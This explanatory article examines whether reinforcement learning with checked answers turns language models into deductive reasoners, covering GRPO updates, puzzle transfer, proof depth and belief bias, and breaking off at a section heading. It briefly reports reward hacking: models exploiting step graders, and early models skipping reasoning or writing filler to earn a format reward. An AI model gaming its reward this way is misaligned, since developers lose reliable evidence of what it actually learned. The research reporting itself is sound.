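# Can reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turn a pre-trained language model into a deductive reasoner?

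## How language models are trained on text and then on checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. Developers use RLVR on models that have already learned to predict text. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, credit this combination with most of neural networks' recent progress on reasoning tasks.

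It is less clear how the later stage changes the model. A deductive reasoner, roughly, draws only conclusions that must be true if its premises are true, and a program that checks final answers does not check whether they follow from the premises. The dispute over RLVR depends on details of the training, beginning with what a model can already do before it is rewarded.

### Predicting text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes the tokens so far and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, the software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) depends on this variation.

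In pre-training, the first stage, the network works through a very large body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. For MiMo, a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in 2025, this meant 25 trillion tokens, according to Nathan Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*. Training tries to make a single number small, the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

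Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the tokens of the text, $\theta$ is the set of network parameters (its billions of adjustable numbers), and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the network computes with them. The actual next token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the network gave it 0.01. After each batch of text, an optimiser shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

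The formula does not distinguish between a token that follows logically from the earlier ones and one that just tends to come next. Still, a model gains some ability to solve problems by learning to predict text that includes textbooks, proofs and program code. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a model with 7 billion parameters straight after pre-training on text rich in mathematics. With a few worked examples in the prompt, it solved 64.2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 36.2% of those in MATH, a set of competition problems. Researchers call a model that has only been pre-trained a base model.

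### Imitating worked examples

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same next-token loss to questions with chosen solutions. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes each example as a triplet of an input question, an expert's reasoning and a final answer. Training raises the probability of the reasoning and the answer, token by token, given the question. The model learns to imitate the expert's solutions, including any mistakes in them.

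The reasoning in the middle is an example of a chain of thought, the text that a model writes between the question and its final answer. A model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 might list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, add them one at a time, and end with 77. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use a written running total in later steps. A chain of thought is part of the model's output, and it may or may not describe the computation inside the network that produced the answer.

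Good solutions are expensive if people have to write them, so developers often use solutions generated by models. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), a model attempts many problems, a program discards the attempts with wrong answers, and the model then trains on the rest as if they were expert demonstrations. In distillation, the solutions come from a different model, usually a stronger one. For example, DeepSeek made small reasoning models by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on the outputs of its much larger R1. Raschka notes in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* that this fine-tuning used no reinforcement learning.

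### One update, step by step

RLVR needs no demonstrations. It needs questions and a way to check answers, and it aims at the highest expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\; o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[\, r(o,a) \,\big]$$

In this formula, $q$ is a question from the training set $D$, $a$ is its reference answer, $o$ is an attempt that the model writes, and $r(o,a)$ is 1 if the final answer in $o$ is correct and 0 if it is not. So $J$ is the share of attempts that are correct. The checker is an ordinary program, and its output doesn't show which parameters to change. The algorithm therefore samples attempts, scores them, and makes each one more or less probable according to its score.

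The most common such algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. For each update, the model first writes a group of attempts at each question. In the training run that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per update.

A program then checks the answer. For mathematics, developers instruct the model to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a few lines of code extract the number and compare it with the reference. For programming, the checker runs the model's code on test cases. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual rule, which gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit.

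The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$. Take eight attempts, three of them right. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation of three ones and five zeros is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625}$, about 0.484. Each right attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The three positive numbers and the five negative ones cancel exactly, as they always must.

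The size of the push depends on how the rest of the group did:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard problem counts for a lot, and so does a lone failure on an easy one.

Last comes the change to the parameters. In the simplified form that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the direction of the change is

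$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one advantage applies to all of them. In the example, the update pushes every token of the three right attempts up with weight 1.29 and every token of the five wrong attempts down with weight 0.77. The algorithm cannot identify which line of a solution earned the reward, so it also pushes up a detour in a right attempt and pushes down a sound step in a wrong one. Over many attempts, a step that appears more often in successes than in failures becomes more likely on balance.

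Full versions of GRPO use two methods to limit how much the model changes. Clipping, which GRPO takes from an older algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), removes the incentive to move a probability very far in a single update. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a frozen reference copy of itself. Many developers set that penalty to zero for mathematics, according to Lambert, but they have been using it again in long training runs where models use tools. GRPO differs from PPO mainly in how it estimates the expected reward. PPO trains an additional network, often as large as the model itself, to make this estimate, while GRPO uses the group's average reward, which saves a lot of memory.

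Shao and colleagues also show that all these methods multiply the same log-probability gradient by some number. In SFT the number is 1 for every example. In RFT it is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, so the model learns nothing from wrong attempts. GRPO uses wrong attempts too, giving them a negative number. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, GRPO beat a version of RFT that, like GRPO, drew fresh attempts from the current model, although the scores GRPO used in that comparison came from a trained network rather than a checker.

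### What the score leaves out

The usual reward depends only on the final answer. *Native Reasoning Models* states that the objective "reinforces any reasoning trace" that yields a correct answer. In the primes example, an attempt that counts 1 as a prime should get 78, but if it also adds one too few, it gets 77 and earns the same reward as a flawless attempt or a lucky guess.

Some developers have also tried scoring the individual steps. Shao and colleagues trained a network to grade each step and got better results than with a single grade at the end. But a network can grade steps wrongly, and DeepSeek decided against such graders for reasoning tasks because it found that in large training runs models learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking. Apart from correct answers, DeepSeek rewarded its first reasoning model only for format. The model had to put its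 reasoning between two markers, but could write anything there.

A second problem arises when every attempt in a group fails. All the rewards are then 0, so each equals the mean. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula as written divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) shows the usual fix, a small constant in the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. The group then contributes nothing to the update, whether the attempts were nearly right or nonsense. A group in which every attempt succeeds also contributes nothing, but that matters less because the model can already solve the problem.

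On hard problems, every attempt in a group often fails. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success about 85% of the time. At one success in a thousand, the figure is above 98%. Many developers therefore test their problems beforehand and keep those that the model solves in roughly 20% to 80% of attempts. Lambert found this practice in at least seven model reports. RLVR can't reward a solution that the model never writes, so problems it never solves become useful only if training on other problems first enables it to solve them sometimes. Whether that happens is a large part of the dispute.

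### How it became a standard stage

Training on attempts that reach the right answer goes back at least to the "self-taught reasoner" work of 2022. The parts of the present method arrived separately in 2024. In February, Shao and colleagues published GRPO, using rewards from a trained network. In November, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) kept PPO but replaced the trained network with a checking program, and gave the method its name. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with a checkable constraint. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

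In January 2025, DeepSeek combined GRPO with checked answers on a far larger scale, a few months after the American company OpenAI had released o1, the first prominent model of this type. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, with RLVR directly after pre-training. It skipped SFT because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. Over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's competition-mathematics scores rose steeply. Its chains of thought also became much longer, and they were hard to read, sometimes mixing English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the released model, R1, with SFT on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between RLVR and SFT.

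Other developers followed within months. A table in Lambert's textbook lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats RLVR as a routine part of fine-tuning.

### The question and two answers to it

The debate about what RLVR does relies heavily on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. For a problem with *c* correct attempts out of *n*, researchers estimate pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For the group of eight with three successes, this gives 0.375 at *k* = 1 and about 0.93 at *k* = 4.

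A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tested whether training changes such circuits by tracing them in a small mathematics model at successive points during GRPO. It looked for newly active attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another.

Sceptics think RLVR only makes a base model's good outputs more frequent, rather than turning it into a deductive reasoner. Shao and colleagues found in 2024 that after reinforcement learning, the most common answer among a model's attempts was right more often, but pass@k had not improved. They concluded that training seemed to promote correct answers that were already among the model's likely ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested many models and concluded more generally that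 the reasoning paths of RLVR-trained models are ones the base model would already produce if sampled often enough, so the base model sets the upper bound. On this account, distillation can exceed that bound because it brings in new reasoning patterns from another model.

Wen and colleagues argue the opposite. They say pass@k overstates how well base models reason, because these models often reach a right answer through a faulty chain of thought. Sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so rewarding right answers should, on average, favour sound reasoning even though no one checks the steps. When they counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought were correct, the RLVR-trained model scored higher than its base model at every *k* they tried, up to 1,024. The most ambitious version of this view also covers the network's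 internal computation. It holds that if valid inference is what reliably earns the reward, training should select circuits that follow the deductive structure of the problems.

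## What a deductive reasoner must be able to do, and how rewarded models score

### Three standards for deduction

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole et al., 2025) defines deduction as deriving conclusions from the given premises, without outside knowledge. Induction instead goes from examples to a general rule, and abduction goes from an observation to its most plausible explanation.

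An argument is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if a premise is false: "All mammals live on land. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales live on land." Here the first premise is false. An invalid argument can have a true conclusion: "All roses are plants. Some plants have thorns. Therefore some roses have thorns." All three sentences are true, but if cacti were the only plants with thorns, the premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false.

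People may judge whether a model reasons deductively by any of three standards. The first, right conclusions, requires the model's final answers to follow from the premises. The second, valid steps, requires every step in the chain of thought to be a valid inference. The third, rule-following computation, requires the network components that produce the answer to carry out the inference, for instance by combining the two premises that together imply the answer.

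A small Knights and Knaves puzzle shows how a reasoner can meet one standard without meeting another. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave."

If Oliver is a knight, his statement is true, so its two halves are both true or both false. The half that says he is a knight is true, so the other half is too, and Zoey is a knave. If Oliver is a knave, his statement is false, so exactly one half is true. "Oliver is a knight" is false, so "Zoey is a knave" must be true. Either way, Zoey is a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so Oliver is a knight.

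A model that guesses at random gets this puzzle right one time in four. A model could do better with a spurious rule, a pattern that often yields the right answer without being a valid inference. The rule "whoever accuses someone else is the knave" works here, but it fails if Oliver instead says that both of them are knights, because then Zoey is the knight. A model might even choose its answer with such a rule and then write plausible-looking steps that lead to it.

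In one of the solutions that Xie and colleagues print, a model they trained with RLVR reaches a correct conclusion by an invalid step. In this puzzle, William says that he and Chloe are both knights. The model wrote that it could not yet tell whether Chloe was a knight, then ruled out William as a knight because that would lead to a contradiction, although it had not found one. Reaching the contradiction takes several more steps. If William is a knight, then Chloe is too, so her claim that Lily is a knight is true, and so is Lily's claim that William is a knave.

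### What a base model's valid conclusions are worth

Researchers were testing deduction in language models well before RLVR. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) traces one line of this work to a 2022 study, which found that a syllogism's content biases large language models' judgments of its validity, much as it does people's.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, doubt that such tests measure reasoning at all in base models. Pre-training optimises for what they call linguistic plausibility, not for correctness or validity. They compare a base model to an image classifier trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. If it guessed the sex of older patients badly, this would be little evidence of how well a classifier trained to predict sex would do.

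Chan and colleagues argue that predicting good pre-training text well doesn't require a model to always reason well, because such text contains bad reasoning alongside plenty of sound reasoning. Textbooks, for example, show common mistakes in order to explain them. If a base model continues a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then explains why it is wrong, it has predicted a textbook correctly.

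They then show how valid conclusions could come about without any logic. Suppose a model had only two circuits, both of which other researchers had already found in real networks. One picks out the name that has appeared only once so far. The other, known as an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Give this model the following text:

> If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,

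"Ann" has appeared twice and "Sam" once, so the model writes "Sam", and then copies "made dinner". The conclusion is valid. Now change the second sentence:

> If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,

The same two circuits produce "Ann had lunch", which is an example of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Sam may have cooked even though Ann skipped lunch.

To test whether real models behave this way, Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, 7,600 prompts of the valid form and 7,600 matching prompts of the invalid form. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with exactly the text that the copying mechanism predicts. A few did not, notably a small Gemma 3 model that often gave the predicted text for the valid form but not for the invalid one. In the outputs of these exceptions, the researchers found errors such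 as a changed verb tense or the statement that Ann had dinner, but no sign that the models had detected the fallacy.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the argument about objectives does. A model can have a real ability that its training never aimed at, just as a tumour classifier might also predict patients' sex quite well. The prompts test one pair of argument forms and don't instruct the model to draw only conclusions that follow. But the results show that a valid conclusion from a base model is weak evidence that the model computed it by following a rule, because the same models draw the invalid conclusion in the paired form just as readily.

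The argument also affects how to interpret gains from RLVR, which Chan and colleagues count as post-training that makes correctness the objective. A model may score higher after RLVR because it reasons better, or because it now reliably attempts the question and puts its answer where the checker reads it.

A high score on problems like those in training therefore isn't enough. The definition of deduction implies four further requirements. A deductive reasoner should handle long proofs, because an inference rule works as well the fiftieth time as the first. Its skill should transfer between puzzles and algebra, because the same rules apply in both. It should withhold an answer when the premises don't settle the question. And its accuracy shouldn't vary with the subject of the premises, because validity doesn't depend on what they are about.

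### Depth

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaleLogic, a problem generator for measuring how much training longer proofs require. Each problem lists some facts and rules, followed by four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows. The generator works backwards from a conclusion, adding premises that would yield it, then premises that would yield those, until the proof has the required depth. It builds a proof for each candidate, then breaks three of the proofs by deleting or altering one premise in each. The candidates look alike, so a model has to trace the proofs to tell which one is intact. The facts are in random order, and the properties are made-up five-letter words, so general knowledge doesn't help.

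The problems vary in the depth of the proof and the richness of the logic, which the researchers call expressiveness. At the simplest of five levels of expressiveness, every rule has the form "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal". The next three levels add "and", "not" and "or", one at a time, and the richest adds rules that apply to anyone, such as "if anyone is a cat, then they are a mammal".

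For each setting the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training. They used a variant of GRPO with a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise, and counted the updates $T$ that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. Over the depths they tried, the cost followed a power law:

$$T = a \cdot D^{\gamma}$$

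where $D$ is the maximum proof depth in training and $a$ is a constant. The exponent $\gamma$ was 1.05 for if-then rules alone, 1.67 with "and", 1.77 with "not" as well, and 2.60 for the full logic. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubles the cost of training in the simplest logic, and multiplies it by about six in the richest. An exponent close to 1 means that each extra step costs about the same as the one before, which is what one would expect if the model were learning to chain one more inference. The order in which the generator introduces "not" and "or" does not explain the pattern, since adding "or" raised the exponent whether or not "not" was already there.

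An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar exponents, from 0.99 to 2.53. The fits use only a handful of depths per setting, mostly with one training run each, and Wang and colleagues present the power law only as a description of the range they tested. The exponent also depends on the mix of training problems. For the logic with "and", it was 1.33 when depth increased gradually during training, 1.70 with all depths mixed from the start, and 2.36 with only the deepest problems. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so shallow problems probably help by supplying early successes.

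Models trained on deeper proofs also solved problems that needed deeper proofs than any in their training, so they had not just learned to handle one size of problem. But in the richest logic, the accuracy of the models trained to depths of 12 and 14 fell to about chance at three times their training depth.

A deductive reasoner may solve fewer problems as proofs get longer, because each step is another chance for error. But if a fixed share of steps went wrong at random, a model that solved 80% of problems at depth 14 would solve about half at depth 42, since $0.8^3$ is 0.51. Random guessing would score 25%. The drop looks steeper than random errors alone would produce, unless the work per problem grows faster than the depth or the model reaches its output limit.

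Wang and colleagues also tested six larger models without special training, giving each 30 problems per depth. All six did worse on deeper problems. At depth 28, the trained 4-billion-parameter model chose correctly 40% of the time, which only the largest Qwen3.5 model matched. The six included GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison does not show how well the strongest current models would do.

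In ScaleLogic, a theorem prover can also check every statement in a solution against the premises. The researchers took 1,768 solutions with correct answers from a model trained on the richest logic to depth 8, and extracted every plain assertion about who has which property, about 50 per solution. Of these assertions, 94.6% followed from the premises. In 89.4% of the solutions, the final answer followed from what the model had already asserted. The researchers regard the remaining 10.6% as an upper bound on unsupported answers, because their method also rejects solutions that skip a step or proceed by elimination.

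These figures are high for a model whose reward ignored the steps, but they mean that a typical correct solution still contained two or three false assertions. The check is also more lenient than requiring every step to be valid, because a statement can follow from the premises without following from anything the model has written down.

### Transfer

In the best-known experiment on transfer, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven characters. They rewarded the answer and the format separately, and tightened the format rules several times because early versions of the model skipped the reasoning or wrote filler instead.

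Average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight characters, more than any training puzzle had, it rose from 1% to 67%. The model also improved on two American mathematics competitions, by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the easier AMC, although it had not trained on mathematics. The competition gains are relative to the starting score, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as a 125% improvement.

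To find out whether the model had memorised its puzzles, the researchers altered them slightly. In the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, they changed Zoey's statement to "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight". Oliver's statement still makes Zoey a knave, so what Zoey says is false and neither of them is a knight. One new sentence has turned Oliver from a knight into a knave, and a model that remembers the old answer will get it wrong. The memorisation score is

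$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \cdot (1 - \text{CR})$$

where Acc is accuracy on the training puzzles and CR is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. A model that solves 90% of the originals and keeps 80% of those would score 0.18. Under rejection fine-tuning (RFT), this score climbed quickly while accuracy on new puzzles barely moved. Under RLVR, accuracy on new puzzles rose much further with little or no rise in memorisation. The RFT model imitated only the shortest correct solutions, however, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

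Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, tried a wider range of puzzles and found less. They trained models on seven types, including Sudoku, Knights and Knaves and "zebra" puzzles, in which the solver matches people to attributes such as house colours. Besides the final answer, their reward scored intermediate steps. Training on all seven types raised the average over seven mathematics tests from 44.5% to 48.2%, but the gain was very uneven:

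| Test | Before | After training on all seven puzzle types |
|---|---|---|
| Gaokao2024 | 32.97 | 47.25 |
| AMC23 | 47.50 | 55.00 |
| AIME24 | 13.33 | 20.00 |
| MATH | 66.34 | 67.26 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.59 | 31.85 |
| GSM8K | 92.34 | 91.58 |
| Minerva-MATH | 26.47 | 24.26 |

The first three tests account for the whole rise in the average, and scores on the other four fell slightly overall. AIME24 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so the gains are two and three problems, respectively. Training on zebra puzzles alone lowered the average to 43.95%. Training on Knights and Knaves alone raised it to 45.75% but didn't change the AMC23 score, so the AMC gain in *Logic-RL* seems less likely to be a general effect of that type of puzzle.

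ScaleLogic provides better evidence, because Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of training on the same problems. They scored their models on eight tests of mathematics and science. The starting model averaged 49.4%. Training on if-then rules alone took it to about 52% at most, while the richest logic at depth 14 took it to 60.1%. For a smaller run at depth 8, they added controls:

| Training on the same problems | New ScaleLogic problems | Average of eight other tests |
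|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Reward for the right answer | 90.3 | 55.7 |
| Reward for correct format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| Random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |

The format-only run addresses the concern that Chan and colleagues raised. If the gain came from presenting answers properly, this run should have shown it too, but it did not. The model rewarded for right answers also improved on logic puzzles from other sources, rising from 64.7% to 75.1% on a set of zebra puzzles.

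The fine-tuned model solved more ScaleLogic problems than the rewarded model, and a larger share of its written assertions (98.2%) followed from the premises. But it lost half of its score on everything else, and on the zebra puzzles it fell to 4.1%. A model can evidently reach right conclusions and write valid steps on one kind of problem while its reasoning collapses on others.

Imitation alone can also produce transfer. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) had two larger models write out solutions to symbolic problems in deduction, induction and abduction, then trained two 8-billion-parameter models to imitate those solutions. Scores on realistic tasks in ordinary language, such as detective stories and checking claims from Twitter, rose by up to 14.6 points, and training on deduction generally helped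 most. The deduction solutions they imitated averaged over 1,000 tokens. The model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned averaged under seven assertions per solution, which suggests that the proofs it had imitated were terse. The style of the demonstrations may matter as much as the choice between imitation and reward.

The pre-training data for all these models is unknown, so some of the apparent transfer could be the recovery of skills they already had. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, avoided this problem by training a small model (107 million parameters) from scratch. They trained and tested it on short stories in which people own, exchange and damage objects. The pre-training stories had at most four events in the target object's history and few distractions. The researchers then applied GRPO with 15 selections of problems and tested each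 resulting model on stories with up to ten such events and many more distractions.

The tests cover four kinds of reasoning. In the deductive tasks, the model follows events forward to work out, for example, who has the red ball at the end. In the abductive tasks, it is given the outcome and must recover a missing event. The other tasks involve inferring rules about family relations and drawing analogies. An attempt counts as correct only if both the answer and the written trace match the correct ones, and most of the reward also depended on the trace.

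The improvement in deduction transferred to combinations of depth and distraction that GRPO had not covered, where the gain was roughly half to 70% of the gain on those it had. Abduction got worse on average after GRPO. For 6 of the 10 selections that the researchers tested for significance, the loss was too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. Versions with up to a billion parameters scored higher on both, but still did much better on deduction (65.5%) than on abduction (33.5%). Large public models show the same gap. With three worked examples in its prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83% on the deductive tasks and 27% on the abductive ones.

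Abduction is not generally deduction, but when the outcome leaves only one possible missing event, finding that event is a deduction in the other direction. A model that had learned the rules of this world in a general form should be able to use them both ways. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once and gave abduction fewer than half as many training problems as deduction, so the size of the gap between the two tasks is uncertain. Still, worse performance on abduction is consistent with a model that has learned a procedure for running events forward and not much more.

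### Withholding a conclusion

ScaleLogic always includes one right option, so a model never has to answer that nothing follows. Liu and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using two datasets. In GraphLA, the model must work through a chain of 5 to 14 equations to find the price of a dish. Each equation relates the prices of dishes, such as one dish costing some multiple of another plus a few dollars. In half of the problems, the researchers removed one equation from the chain, so the price cannot be determined and the right answer is "Unknown". In GraphLI, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a chain of 15 logical implications, and in half of the problems it does not.

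They trained three small Qwen models. The table shows accuracy on GraphLA, in per cent, with solvable problems first and unsolvable ones second:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 / 18.9 | 0.0 / 16.8 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.7 / 99.7 | 4.0 / 31.6 | 33.3 / 99.7 |
| GRPO | 0.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 |
| GRPO, easy problems first | 99.0 / 89.2 | 0.0 / 100 | 94.9 / 99.3 |
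| ANCHOR | 39.4 / 91.9 | 22.9 / 98.3 | 99.3 / 99.3 |

After plain GRPO, all three models answered "Unknown" to every problem. A model that does this avoids unsupported conclusions without doing any reasoning, so accuracy on unsolvable problems is meaningful only alongside accuracy on solvable ones.

The arithmetic of GRPO explains this outcome. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 0.7% of the solvable problems. A group of eight attempts has about a 5% chance of containing a success, so in nearly every group all the attempts fail and the group contributes nothing to learning. On the unsolvable problems the model was right 18.9% of the time, which gives a group of eight about an 81% chance of containing at least one success. Nearly all the early learning therefore pushes the model towards "Unknown". On GraphLI, the same model collapsed to "Yes" instead, giving that answer to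 every question after fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, ANCHOR, inserts a correct worked solution into every group as if the model had written it. If the model's other seven attempts fail, the inserted solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so there is always something to learn from. The researchers prove that this adds the following term to the GRPO update:

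$$\frac{\hat{A}^{*}}{G\,|y^{*}|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^{*}|}\alpha_t(\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^{*}$ is the inserted solution, $|y^{*}|$ is its length in tokens, $\hat{A}^{*}$ is its advantage and $G$ is the group size. The factor $\alpha_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability before the update, or zero once clipping applies. Apart from these weights, the term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, so ANCHOR in effect does imitation and RLVR at the same time.

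With ANCHOR, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 99.3% on both kinds of problem. The other two models improved on solvable problems but still failed most of them. On GraphLI, where guessing gives 50%, scores were 78% to 86% with ANCHOR and 50% to 78% with plain GRPO.

ANCHOR needs worked solutions, which RLVR is supposed to do without. But the row for easy problems first shows plain GRPO without demonstrations, starting on problems with 5 dishes instead of 15. Two of the three models trained this way learned both to solve the hard problems and to recognise the unsolvable ones. On GraphLI, this approach beat ANCHOR alone for all three models. So a reward for right answers can teach a model to withhold a conclusion, provided that the model sometimes succeeds at both kinds of problem early on. That early success depends on how easy the first problems are, and when they had 8 dishes rather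 than 5, the 3-billion-parameter model learned nothing.

### Independence from subject matter

People tend to misjudge valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, like the one about whales at the start of this section, and invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the one about roses. Psychologists call this belief bias. Language models have it too, and not only with syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that other researchers have found it across various inference rules of propositional logic, the logic of "if", "and", "or" and "not".

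The usual test compares accuracy on syllogisms where logic and belief agree with accuracy on those where they conflict. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that 14 models were on average 10.8 percentage points less accurate when the two conflicted. Some had almost no gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% when logic and belief agreed and 98.6% when they conflicted, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 99.2% and 98.4%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 85.3% to 53.6%.

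Reasoning training may not explain the small gaps. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-Next 80B, a model built to write a long chain of thought before it answers, fell from 86.3% to 58.3%, so a long chain of thought evidently doesn't remove the bias by itself. The near-perfect scores don't rule out a bias either, because a model that gets almost every item right has little room to show one. Harder syllogisms might reveal it.

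*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) reports similar results on a Japanese test set of syllogisms that conflict with common beliefs. Models optimised for reasoning, such as GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, came close to human consistency, and older models specialised in Japanese did much worse despite their fluency. Even so, the paper concludes that belief bias remains a limitation across different kinds of model and training.

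The organisers of a 2026 competition on syllogisms built the bias into the scoring. As *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* explains, the score for each system was

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{CE})}$$

where CE, the content effect, measures how much accuracy depends on what the syllogisms are about. A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy, and one with a content effect of 1 has its accuracy divided by about 1.7. Raw accuracy alone would hide the difference between a system that follows the form of an argument and one that leans on believable conclusions.

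The evidence about RLVR is thinner on this mark than on the other three. The models in these comparisons differ in size, pre-training data and much else besides reward, so a small gap in one of them can't be credited to RLVR. ScaleLogic can't supply the missing evidence, because it uses made-up words, and a model has no beliefs about those that could bias it. A model could trace proofs perfectly with nonsense words and still make mistakes when the premises are about real things, such as whales.

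## The argument that checked rewards select deductive circuits

High scores on deep proofs and new puzzles don't explain why a reward that ignores the reasoning would favour valid reasoning. One explanation is that training, like natural selection, selects valid inference because it earns the most reward.

The argument has no standard statement. The following version is a reconstruction:

1. In the training domain, valid inference from the premises fixes the answer.
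2. Over many varied problems, only computations that track inference are reliably right.
3. Each update strengthens whatever computation raises the reward relative to the model's other attempts.
4. The base model already contains computations that track inference, at least weakly.

Therefore, training leaves a network whose working circuits mirror the deductive structure of the problems.

The link between sound reasoning and reward comes from Wen and colleagues. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) are theoretical studies of what the updates select. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) and the paper by Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this selection can produce a general procedure in very simple models. The argument's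 conclusion about circuits in large models goes further than any of these papers.

### What one update strengthens

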